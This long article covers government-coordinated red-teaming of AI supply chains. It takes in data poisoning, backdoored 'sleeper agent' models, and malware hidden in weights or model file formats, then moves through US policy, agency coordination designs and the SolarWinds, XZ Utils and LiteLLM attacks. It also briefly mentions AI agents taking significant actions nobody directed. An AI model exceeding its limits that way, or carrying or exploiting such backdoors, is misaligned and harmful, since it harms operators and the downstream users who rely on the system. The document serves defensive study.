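# Government-Coordinated Red-Teaming of AI Supply Chains

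## What an AI supply chain is and what it means to red-team one

In government-coordinated red-teaming of AI supply chains, state security agencies organise simulated attacks on the parts companies assemble into AI systems, to find weak points before a hostile government or criminal group does. Much of this is still planned. US directives of June 2026 call for joint red-team exercises with AI companies. Most of the methods come from older fields such as software security, banking supervision and military exercises.

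An AI supply chain is everything that outside parties, or earlier stages of the work, contribute to an AI system. In October 2025, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, listed six components: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. It kept the same six when it revised the document in March 2026 with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The Australian Signals Directorate's change log, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists the additions, which include advice on quarantining outside data and on testing whether a model performs as expected.

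Some definitions also include people and organisations, such as the one in the Atlantic Council's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (2025). People matter because deceiving a contractor may be easier than altering a chip. But an attacker would mostly use a person to reach one of the six components, so those six still work as a list of targets.

### One system, from data to deployment

Suppose an electricity company wants an assistant that reads engineers' fault reports and drafts repair orders. It would probably hire a software firm to adapt a general-purpose base model from a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models), rather than train a model from scratch.

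The developer began by gathering training data. It collected text from the public web, bought some datasets and paid contractors to write and grade example answers, so many strangers contributed to the data. Any of them could attempt data poisoning, which means putting material into training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The agencies warn that poisoning is hard to detect in large datasets, especially when someone altered the data at its source. A checksum, a short number that changes whenever a file changes, cannot detect poisoning at the source because it only confirms that a copy matches what the publisher posted, and the publisher may have posted poisoned data.

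Training turns the data into model weights, the numbers that make up a model. Anyone who has the weights can run, study or alter the model. The software firm trains the base model further on the company's old fault reports, which is called fine-tuning, and saves the result as a file. The agencies warn that some file formats can carry code that runs as soon as a user loads the model, and that an attacker can also hide pieces of malware among the weights, which antivirus programs do not usually scan.

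Both firms rely on software libraries that neither of them wrote, such as PyTorch, which in turn depend on other libraries. An attacker can publish a malicious package under a name close to that of a popular one, or compromise the real one. In 2024, an AI library was compromised and its users installed cryptocurrency-mining malware with it. The computing takes place in a cloud provider's data centre, on accelerators, which are chips specialised for AI arithmetic. The agencies judge that most infrastructure and hardware risks mirror those of conventional systems, though accelerators add drivers and firmware (the low-level software that operates a device) that attackers can target.

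The last part of the supply chain is third-party services, which may span all the other parts. The software firm might host the assistant on machines that it shares with other customers, and pay another firm to watch the logs. The agencies warn that such arrangements can make it unclear who is responsible for what. The electricity company has signed only one contract and cannot see most of the parties described above, so the agencies want organisations to demand an AI bill of materials, which lists a system's components and where they came from. A red team would also want this list before choosing a target.

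### How a model differs from ordinary software

A reviewer who suspects tampering in an ordinary program can read its source code, compare two versions line by line, and check each function against a written specification. These methods reveal little about a model. The code that trains and runs it may be short and contain nothing malicious, because the model's behaviour comes from its weights, and there is no specification to check those billions of learned numbers against.

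*Managing Supply Chain Risk to Machine Learning*, which the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center wrote in 2022, describes a model that classified a photograph of a panda as a gibbon, with high confidence, after a change so slight that a child would still recognize the panda. Researchers had no agreed explanation for the error, whereas the center argued that in traditional software the code accounts for every outcome. The attacker altered only the input, so this was not a supply-chain attack, but the center was concerned that someone who knows or controls part of the supply chain can produce such failures more easily.

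A backdoor is harder to test for. It is planted behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input, the trigger, appears. The agencies recommend performance tests to detect poisoning, and these should catch tampering that makes a model generally worse. But by the agencies' own definition, a backdoored model performs normally when the trigger is absent. If the trigger is five words in a fixed order, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible sequences, too many to try. The agencies also warn that comparing a model with reference data is worthless if the attacker has compromised the reference data too. One way to measure how much a detection method catches is a seeded test, in which a red team plants known flaws and testers measure the share the defenders find.

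The frontier developer in the example also sells the same base model to hospitals and banks. Each fine-tunes it for its own purposes, but a flaw in the base model may survive in every product. The counterintelligence office noted that inputs that fool one model often fool another with a different architecture. It concluded that assessing a model requires knowing how it was trained, on what data, and who had access to it. That is a lot to expect of an electricity company, which is one reason to test models near the source, where one finding can also protect many buyers.

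### What counts as red-teaming

The *red team* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a red team as a group of people authorised to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation. The defenders, called the blue team, try to detect and stop the attack, and the exercise is partly meant to find out what works for them. The University at Albany (2019) uses the term more broadly, for any simulation of an adversary's decisions or behaviour that is used to improve defences, which could include a discussion around a table. NIST's narrower definition is more useful for supply chains, where the aim is to learn whether an attack would succeed.

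People often use the term red-teaming for several related activities. The simplest is the vulnerability scan, an automated search for known flaws. A scanner would compare every library in the electricity company's assistant with a list of faulty versions and report the matches. The Center for Internet Security (CIS) complains that people confuse this with a penetration test, in which testers exploit the flaws to see how far an attacker could get. Penetration testers mostly look for combinations of flaws, according to NIST's *penetration testing* entry. An outdated library might let them get into one server, and a password left there might give them access to the store of approved models. They work within limits of time, resources and skill, according to the federal security control in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*. A clean result therefore means only that these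 testers did not get in under those limits.

In an audit, the auditor compares records and controls with a standard instead of attacking the system, and might ask whether the software firm kept a signed record of who approved each version of the model. A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which nobody touches a system. Under the NIST definition that Ayala (2016) reproduces, staff meet in a room and talk through what they would do in an emergency while a facilitator asks them questions.

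A red-team exercise starts from an adversary's goal, such as getting an altered model into the company's control room unnoticed. The team may pursue that goal through a software library, a labelling contractor or a phone call to the help desk. The federal control on such exercises, in ATO Pathways' *CA 8.2*, covers deception of staff as well as technical attacks, and covers testing the organisation's ability to defend itself as well as finding holes in its systems. The test of the defenders is only realistic if most of them do not know about it. A control team, made up of a few people inside the organisation who know about the test and can stop it, therefore oversees the exercise. Written rules of engagement set out what the red team may and may not touch, and when it must stop. An exercise that attacks live systems and is based on intelligence about the adversaries the organisation actually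 faces is usually called a threat-led penetration test, although by the distinctions above it is a red-team exercise.

How much a red team can find in a model depends on the team's access. With black-box access, it sees only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box access adds some or all of the weights, code, data and training records.

### Whether this is just software testing

In 2024 two officials of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) argued that AI red-teaming needs no separate discipline. Spring and Bawa, in *AI Red Teaming*, define it as third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems, and place it inside the testing, evaluation, verification and validation that software engineers have practised for more than forty years. (The adversary, central to NIST's definition, has dropped out of theirs.)

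They answer three claims that AI is special. The first is that AI raises new safety risks, and they reply with the example of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software carried out operations in the wrong order and caused several deaths in the 1980s. The second is that AI needs unusual testing for reliability in unfamiliar situations, and they reply that the makers of automatic brakes already have to allow for slick roads and unexpected pedestrians. The third is that AI is unpredictable, and they reply that other software is too. In 2021, for example, a flaw in the web server NGINX meant that changing one or a few bytes of incoming data could give an attacker full control of the machine. They also cite Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no general procedure can decide any non-trivial question about what programs do. They concede that AI requires some adaptation, but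 not enough to justify a drastically different approach, and they warn against building parallel testing processes for similar purposes.

They are surely right about most of the supply chain. Four of its six components are software, infrastructure, hardware and services, which testers know how to attack. Even the counterintelligence office, which considers machine learning fundamentally different, wrote that the existing frameworks for supply-chain risk are adequate and that the difficulty is in applying them.

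The comparison with ordinary software fits data and models poorly. The Therac-25 fault was hard to locate, but an engineer could find it in the code and change it. A backdoor in a model isn't in a line of code that an engineer can fix. Rice's theorem supports the comparison less than it seems to, because it only rules out a method that works for every program. Engineers can still prove things about a particular program, and they do for some critical code. Nobody can yet do the equivalent for the full behaviour of a large model. The Therac-25 and brake faults were also accidental, whereas someone who plants a backdoor expects tests and tries to pass them. This suggests that a government programme should use ordinary security testing wherever it can and assign its scarce specialists to data and models.

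### Two questions under one word

In AI, "red-teaming" also covers two questions that should be kept separate. The first is what harm the model could help someone do. For example, testers might check whether it will help a user break into a computer network. The second, which a supply-chain red team works on, is whether someone could tamper with the model or steal it.

A model can pass a test for dangerous capabilities and fail one for tampering, or the reverse. The electricity company's assistant may be useless to a terrorist but still do serious damage if an attacker has trained it to misdirect repair crews. Conversely, a model with alarming abilities may be exactly what its developer built. The two tests also require different access. Testers can learn a good deal about capabilities through black-box access, but to search for tampering they soon need to examine training records, suppliers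 and the machines that hold the weights.

They overlap when someone steals a model. A thief with the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and try to train away its refusals, so who could steal the weights matters more when the model's capabilities are more dangerous. Thieves might also take research findings. CBS News, in *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, reported that AI companies had discovered weaknesses in encryption, and noted that thieves might steal any new code-breaking methods from the companies that found them.

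A third problem, which fits neither category, is an AI agent exceeding its limits with no attacker involved. US agencies issued guidance on this in October 2026. According to *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, in The Vanguard USA, the agencies define such incidents as significant actions that neither the operator nor any adversary directed, a definition that excludes sabotage.

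### Why involve a government

The case for government involvement rests on foreign intelligence, a view across companies, and legal power. The NSA collects foreign signals intelligence, so it may learn which suppliers an adversary is studying, and a red team can then imitate a real campaign instead of an imagined one. Agencies can also gather information from several companies. Two frontier developers that buy from the same supplier are unlikely to tell each other about its failures, but both could report to the NSA's AI Security Center and to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. The October guidance asks companies to share incident information with these two bodies, which NSA (2026) now calls the Super Intelligence Security Center and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).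 The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) points out that AI companies can limit private evaluators' access or dispense with them, and a legislature could take that choice away. In the United States, legal power is so far the weakest part of the case, because the model-testing programme in which the NSA has a key role is voluntary, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

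The first objection is a shortage of people who could do the work. The Associated Press found that CAISI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, has no permanent leader, and no longer publishes its research. Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA, which has experience testing critical infrastructure, has no visible part in the White House's new AI task force. The second objection is that the agencies have conflicting missions. The NSA is responsible for both cybersecurity and spying on foreign communications. Security researchers normally practise coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which means they first tell whoever can fix a flaw, then publish after a repair or an agreed delay. But an agency that also spies has a reason to keep quiet about a flaw in a chip that foreign governments use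 too. The NSA also wants AI to help its own analysts, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, so it would be inspecting companies whose products it hopes to use. CAISI has no spying mission, but two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI staff to report to it informally, and critics fear that CAISI's findings could be softened to suit the industry. A developer with customers abroad may well hesitate to give either agency white-box access.

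## Who could run and coordinate the tests

The US government has a written mandate for joint red-team exercises with AI companies, but it leaves open who is in charge. The mandate is a single paragraph, section 4(c), of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June 2026. It gives the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the Director of the NSA 120 days, until 3 October, to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" and help secure the country's most advanced AI. These partnerships may include joint AI red-team exercises, shared threat intelligence, help with vetting staff, joint research and better protection for data centres.

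Because of that "may", the officials could meet the deadline without running a single exercise, and any company can refuse to take part. Agencies have to coordinate their work with industry's and keep the two from conflicting only "when practicable", and the memorandum does not specify who decides when that is. Trump did not rank the four officials. The instruction to act "through the AI Security Center" could apply to all four or only to the NSA, which the center is part of. Trump did not address the memorandum to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department houses CAISI.

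The only attack named in section 4(c) is distillation, a form of theft in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Section 2(c) is a clearer basis for a supply-chain exercise. In it, Trump told agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially alter it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies may enforce this through contracts. A company that sells AI to the Pentagon might accept an exercise to keep its contract, which gives the government more leverage than the word "willing" suggests. The government has less leverage over that company's suppliers.

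No agency or company appears to have announced an exercise under section 4(c) as of early December 2026. On 2 December the NSA published a joint statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. They wrote that the administration was bringing together AI developers, cloud providers, chip designers and manufacturers, and operators of critical infrastructure to harden their systems. Those are the right companies for a supply-chain exercise, but the statement describes the work only in general terms. The lack of an announcement is weak evidence that no exercise has taken place, because agencies might well keep one secret.

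### A benchmark for hacking ability

Three days before the memorandum, Trump signed a separate order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409). He gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA Director decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the Director of CISA and others. A developer may then give the government access to that model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Trump ruled out using this section of the order to create mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

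Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute think tank, objected that only part of this arrangement is voluntary. In a post that Breaking Defense (2026) quoted, he wrote that a company can refuse to hand over its model but cannot refuse the label or contest the secret benchmark behind it.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies at a White House meeting on the voluntary framework in early August (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). An official said that month that the framework was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but the White House had still not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). A coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI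 Framework*, 2026). In late August, it was unclear whether any company had handed over a model through the programme.

The order's benchmark measures how well a model can hack other people's computers, not whether anyone has tampered with the model. A backdoor in the base model behind the electricity company's assistant would probably leave the hacking score unchanged. If that model were mediocre at hacking, it would fall below the threshold for early government access, even if hundreds of hospitals and utilities relied on it.

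According to DiMolfetta, the White House told developers in August that the programme also leaves out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. Companies often get these models through intermediaries who may have altered them, so open-weight models need to be checked for tampering at least as much as closed models do.

A company that takes part may still reveal something useful about its supply chain. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects participants to face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and red-team results. But the order does not require developers to answer such questions, and 30 days is a short time to trace where a training dataset came from. The service also pointed out that the order relies on existing budgets, which leaves unclear who would pay for the new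 work. The memorandum likewise depends on the money Congress has made available.

### The new names

The AI Security Center and CAISI have new names because Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) on 29 September. According to the text in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, agencies must replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" on their websites and in reports, letters and other non-statutory documents. They do not have to change earlier directives, so the June memorandum still refers to the AI Security Center. Trump introduced the name "Department of War" in a separate order in September 2025, and the Congressional Research Service treats it as a secondary name for the Department of Defense.

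### Two red teams at one cloud provider

It matters who is in charge because two agencies could plan overlapping tests. Suppose the NSA learns that a foreign intelligence service has been studying a cloud provider where two frontier developers train their models, and the NSA wants to send in a red team in March. The Department of Energy, whose laboratories rent machines from the same provider, has planned its own test for March. Each agency has obtained consent from a different executive.

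In the second week the provider's defenders notice an intruder. The control team for the NSA's exercise checks its records and finds that the activity is not its red team's. If the intruder is Energy's red team, the provider may needlessly shut down machines that customers are using. It would be worse if the control team had heard a rumour of another test, assumed this was it, and let a real attacker carry on. Even if neither happens, the first red team may put the defenders on alert, and then the second test shows little about how they normally behave.

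To prevent this, somebody has to know about both plans and have the authority to make one agency wait. A short confidential register listing each target, the dates and a telephone number would be enough to keep track of the plans. The four main designs differ in the authority they provide. Several entries in the table are inferences, because nobody has yet used any of these designs for a full supply-chain programme.

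| Design | Who commands | Who pays | Who chooses targets | Who sees results | What happens in March |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agency in the lead | The NSA Director | Defence and intelligence budgets | The NSA, if the company agrees | The NSA and the company, then anyone the NSA chooses | The NSA can move its own test but not Energy's |
| Civilian centre with an interagency group | CAISI chairs, and each agency commands its own staff | CAISI and the member agencies | The members and the company, by agreement | The company and the agencies taking part | Both agencies can learn of the clash, but neither has to give way |
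| New office | A director answering to Defense and Commerce | A shared account | The director, with a committee approving new projects | The office, the company and committees of Congress | The office can refuse to fund one of the tests |
| Open public exercise | The organiser | The organiser and sponsors | The organiser and companies that offer products | Mostly the public | There is no clash, because neither test would take this form |

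### The NSA in the lead

General Paul Nakasone, then director of the NSA, set up the AI Security Center in 2023 to bring together work spread around the agency. Defense Daily's *NSA Consolidates AI Security Activities To Enhance Focus, Nakasone Says* reported that he wanted the Center to understand threats to AI and to help supply national security systems and defence contractors with more secure products. It belongs to the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which already works with private companies. The Washington Times (2024) expected the government's partnerships with AI firms to resemble its work with cybersecurity companies against foreign hackers. But a company needs much more trust to let the agency's red team into its network than to accept a warning about a hacker, which leaves it in control of that network.

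This design is arguably the best for choosing realistic targets, because the NSA can draw on its own foreign intelligence. The agency also has a clear chain of command. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports that in May 2026 officials were discussing a related arrangement in which the Pentagon would lead safety testing of AI for use by federal, state and local government.

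The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, talks about wanting "access" to models, but DiMolfetta notes that this can mean several things. The agency might use a model through the company's service, run it on government machines, or receive it to test the security of classified networks. None of these would necessarily involve examining how the company built the model or who supplied the parts.

Companies also have a recent reason to be wary. The Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax some of its limits on military use of its models. Anthropic sued, and a judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. DiMolfetta reports no allegation that anyone had tampered with the models. A lawyer at another developer could reasonably ask whether a red team's list of real weaknesses might support the next such declaration.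 In a separate dispute over export controls, parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to one of Anthropic's models. A similar loss of access could stop a red-team exercise that had taken months to prepare.

In the March case, the NSA Director can postpone the NSA's test but cannot order the Secretary of Energy to postpone Energy's. To persuade Energy, the NSA might have to explain what it has learned about the foreign service. It could do so because Energy has an intelligence office with cleared staff. This would be harder with a banking supervisor that tests the cloud providers banks use. So this design resolves the conflict only if the president also gives the NSA authority over other agencies' tests, which he has not done in section 4(c).

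### CAISI and its interagency group

CAISI has the working relationships such a programme would need. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) describes it as industry's main contact in government for testing commercial AI. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in addition to its existing ones with OpenAI and Anthropic.

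It also chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which was designed for joint work. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members in November 2024 included the Department of Defense with the NSA, the Department of Energy with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security with CISA, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. Members contribute experts and equipment, and their tasks include joint red-teaming exercises.

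The taskforce has mostly the same limitation as the executive order. Its listed subjects, such as nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyber security and military capabilities, mainly concern what an AI model might help somebody do. Knowing whether a chatbot's advice on pathogens is dangerous doesn't help a biologist break into a cloud provider's administrative accounts. However, the NSA, the Department of Energy and CISA are all members and could supply people with that skill.

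The NSA and the Energy Department could therefore discover at a taskforce meeting that their plans clashed, if both were willing to share them. CAISI could suggest that they run one test together and share the results, and the cloud provider would have a single official to call when its defenders saw an intruder. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and cannot make either agency delay its test. If the NSA refused to reveal a secret operation to the group, the register would lack the entry the provider most needed.

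Funding is another weakness. *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) reports that Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said CAISI lacks the staff and computing power that large technology companies have for rigorous testing. An exercise against a cloud provider needs experienced attackers for weeks, and most of them would have to come from other agencies. Those agencies would then have a strong say in the choice of target, whoever was formally in charge.

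CAISI has also been losing a dispute within the government over who should evaluate models. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) reports that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over this in May 2026. Trump largely settled the dispute in June, when the executive order gave the NSA Director the decision on covered models and gave Commerce a consulting role. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, had said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models useful for hacking, but wanted Commerce to have a role as well.

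Senator Ted Budd argued for a similar combination three weeks after the order. His office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and publish its research where possible. It gave the example of CAISI's public report on security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which helped American businesses decide what to avoid. This is a good argument for keeping a civilian body involved, because the electricity company from the earlier example may be running the flawed product and cannot read a classified report.

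### A new office

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has proposed a new AI Security Office that would start with a $250 million pilot on what the institute calls sleeper agents. These are models with backdoors that an attacker's phrase or an accidental condition could activate. Red teams would test how leading developers select data and how they train models after the initial stage, while blue teams would look for gaps in existing tools for preventing such tampering. The institute modelled the pilot loosely on Eligible Receiver 97, a 1997 US military exercise.

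The Secretaries of Defense and Commerce would create the office by signing an agreement and would choose its director. A deputy from Commerce would handle relations with developers and standards bodies, and a second deputy, from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds high-risk military research, would select the red and blue teams. The office would have fewer than 200 full-time staff and would contract out about 80% of the work to AI developers, start-ups and other firms, using prizes and contracts that avoid many of the usual procurement rules. A committee made up of the Deputy Secretary of Defense (chair), the Director of NIST and a deputy national security adviser would review the office's work each quarter and vote on new projects and budget changes.

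This is the only one of the four designs that starts from the supply-chain question. Its budget is 25 times what CAISI receives in a year. The institute wants participating agencies to draw on a single account, which would give the director real influence over them. The design also specifies in unusual detail who would see the results. The Defense Department's inspector general would have automatic access, committees of Congress would receive a classified annual report, and the civilian committees would get an unclassified account of technical progress. The director could declassify tools and data on a schedule announced in advance.

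The institute argues for a separate office because developers have little motive to do the work while racing each other, research non-profits are too small, and CAISI may lack the remit and flexibility for foundational security research. This argument is plausible for backdoors, which need new methods, but weaker for servers and software libraries, where other agencies already have experienced testers. Spring and Bawa's warning against parallel testing processes applies fairly strongly to that testing.

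Contracting out so much of the work creates conflicts of interest. Few people have the necessary skills, and many of them work for the developers or hope to. If one developer's staff tested a rival's training pipeline, they would learn its weaknesses and perhaps its methods. If a developer won a contract to test itself, the result would be hard to trust. The office would need strict rules about who may test whom, which would further reduce the number of available testers.

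The proposal doesn't fully solve the March case either. The cloud provider would at first be out of scope, because the pilot covers data and training, and the institute would add hardware suppliers and software infrastructure only if the pilot went well. In an expanded programme, the director could decline to fund two tests in the same month. But the Secretary of Energy would not have signed the founding agreement and could pay for a test out of his own budget. The committee could not settle the matter quickly, because it would meet only four times a year. Adding Energy to the agreement and having every participating agency promise to register its tests would solve most of this problem with little added burden.

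### Open public exercises

Some governments have invited outsiders to test AI systems. NIST included red-teaming in the pilot of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority held a challenge in late 2024 in which participants from several Asian countries looked for cultural bias in chatbots' answers. In such exercises, the organiser writes the rules, chooses the products together with the companies that provide them, and publishes much of what participants find.

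Participants usually have only black-box access, so these exercises reveal little about a supply chain. No sensible cloud provider would let strangers attack machines that hospitals depend on. The March clash therefore could not arise, but the provider would also go untested.

Such an event could still help if the organiser planted backdoors in some copies of a small model and let teams with white-box access look for them. Scoring the teams publicly would show which detection methods are worth using in the secret exercises. The event would also help agencies find testers they don't yet employ.

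### Britain and other allies

Britain divides the work by subject. Its AI Security Institute, part of the science and technology ministry, studies and tests frontier models. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises organisations on defending their networks and helps them respond to attacks. Microsoft has similar agreements with the institute and CAISI, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*.

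In the March case this division would probably help, because a cloud provider's network falls to the cyber security centre and the institute would have little reason to plan a separate attack on it. The division would work less well in a longer exercise. If a red team began with a poisoned dataset and ended inside a cloud account, the institute's staff would understand the first step and the centre's staff the last, so the two bodies would need one plan and one control team.

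American officials have a partial mandate to share what they learn with allies. In section 4(e) of the memorandum, Trump asked the Secretary of State for a strategy to share intelligence findings about foreign AI technologies that threaten the United States. That could cover a suspicious chip or a foreign model with a backdoor, but it would not clearly cover a flaw that the NSA found at an American cloud provider. Britain would want to know about such a flaw if its agencies used the provider, but the company might fear losing a foreign customer.

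Allies could begin by exchanging less sensitive material, such as test methods and models with planted flaws, which doesn't reveal weaknesses in anyone's real systems. They could also tell each other which providers they plan to test and when. The large cloud companies operate in many countries, so two governments' red teams could test the same provider at the same time, and no official has authority over both teams.

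### The task force and the accord

In the United States, the "Super Intelligence Force" may be best placed to settle such a clash. Trump announced it on 4 October, the day after the deadline in section 4(c). According to Geller, it will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure and civil society groups. Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026) reported that Jay Clayton will lead it. As Director of National Intelligence, he is one of the four officials in section 4(c). CNA reported that the vice chair is Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology lead. Its leaders could plausibly persuade the NSA and the Department of Energy to keep a common register, and take a dispute to the president if the two could not agree.

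No one has announced that the task force will run or coordinate the tests. CNA describes it as a group of advisers, and its 12 November meeting covered other matters, such as standards for reporting safety incidents and ways to encourage critical industries to report AI-powered attacks.

CISA's reported absence from the task force would hurt a supply-chain programme in particular, because CISA is the agency that deals with utilities, hospitals and local governments, the customers at the end of the chain. In Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), Suzanne Spaulding, who led the office that became CISA, argued that the agency should help develop the government's plan instead of waiting for orders. Michael Daniel, a cyber security coordinator in the Obama White House, said it currently lacks the "bench strength" to take part. Both could be right, in which case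 CISA would need more capacity as well as a seat on the task force. CISA still has a role elsewhere. It helped write the October guidance on AI incidents, signed the December statement, and has duties under Trump's Executive Order 14409, which include helping to run a clearinghouse that deconflicts scanning for software vulnerabilities. Nobody has yet set up a similar service for red-team exercises.

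The White House has also turned to private auditors. On 29 September, the day of the renaming order, technology executives signed a separate accord, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) lists its main elements as internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the company's board. The accord is voluntary. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest cloud providers, are not among them.

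The quickest remedy for the March problem may be for an auditor to check whether a company keeps one list of every test it has agreed to and whether its control team can reach each agency at night. While the exercises are voluntary, the cloud provider has to consent to both, so it can learn of the clash before either agency does and tell one of them to come back in May. To do this, it would have to route every request through one person, including requests from AI developers that want a red team to attack the machines they rent. But a company that can choose between two red teams may choose the less capable one.

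## Choosing which parts of the supply chain to test

A programme that can run only a few exercises a year will leave most of the supply chain untested. Choosing the targets, which testers call scoping, takes four steps: listing what a system depends on, naming the adversary and its aim, finding the components that many systems share, and picking the tests whose results could change a decision.

NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, New Zealand's copy of the joint guidance of March 2026, advises organisations to identify suppliers, manufacturers, distributors, retailers and subcontractors. A bill of materials helps, but it usually covers only what ends up in the product. For the electricity company whose assistant drafts repair orders, it would probably omit the tools that the software firm uses to build and check its code, and the staff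 accounts that can publish a new version. These belong on the list too, because attackers have used both.

An adversary may want to steal a model or data, sabotage a system, plant something for later use, or deny access at a bad moment. The same component needs different tests for different aims. A thief who gets into the company's cloud provider copies a file and leaves, so the test should measure whether anyone notices a large amount of data going out. An adversary who wants the assistant to fail during a storm only has to shut it down, so the test should measure how long the company takes to switch to another provider or to paper.

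The coordinator finds shared components by comparing the lists for many systems and counting how often each supplier appears. The agencies also advise prioritising suppliers that perform critical cyber security functions. These firms are easy to overlook because they look like part of the defence.

Before approving a test, the coordinator should write down what someone would do if the red team got in and what they would do if it didn't. If the two answers are the same, the test isn't worth running. The person who acts can be someone other than the customer. For example, the electricity company may have no other base model to switch to, but the developer could still change who is allowed to alter the model.

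### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

Two attacks on ordinary software show how much the choice of test matters. In the first, Russian intelligence officers got into the build system of SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion program monitors computer networks. They inserted malicious code into Orion updates as the system assembled them. SolarWinds signed the updates and began distributing them in March 2020, and about 18,000 customers downloaded them. The security firm FireEye found the code that December while investigating a break-in at its own offices.

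Customers who checked the update's signature would have found it valid, because SolarWinds had signed the update. A short laboratory test could easily have missed the malicious code too, since it stayed dormant for up to two weeks after installation. A red team told to get unapproved code into a signed update would have had a better chance of exposing the weakness, if SolarWinds had given it access to the build system. Customers could have tested how quickly they would notice an intruder. CISA (2024) describes an unannounced exercise of this kind at a federal agency, in which a red team imitated state hackers and measured how long it could stay on the network.

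XZ Utils is a compression library included in most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan did useful work for the project for about two years and gained the right to publish releases. Two releases in early 2024 contained a backdoor affecting remote logins. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it after about five weeks because logins were taking half a second longer than they should.

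Breaking into the project's servers would have taught a red team little about this weakness, because the attacker already had legitimate access. Comparing the published release with the public source code would have revealed a script that was only in the release, but a reviewer might have ignored it because projects like this one often have innocent differences of that kind. No government should spend two years deceiving a volunteer to test him, so a tabletop exercise on how a stranger could gain publishing rights would be more sensible.

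### LiteLLM, twice in one year

LiteLLM is a software package that lets an application switch between models from different developers. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* (2026) reports that it is downloaded more than 95 million times a month. LiteLLM often handles the secret keys that customers use to pay for AI services, which makes it attractive to thieves.

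On 24 March 2026 a criminal group published two versions of LiteLLM containing malware that stole such keys. The weakness began with another supplier, Aqua, which makes the security scanner Trivy and had disclosed a breach on 1 March. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) reports that Aqua replaced its credentials over several days instead of all at once. The attackers could have used a credential that still worked to steal the new ones, and they compromised Trivy on 19 March. Datadog Security Labs traced the campaign through several other tools to LiteLLM, whose publishing credential had leaked through Trivy.

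Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, reported the malware in LiteLLM, a popular AI proxy. According to The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026), the attack was discovered because the package crashed inside a code editor. Malware with fewer bugs might have gone undetected for longer.

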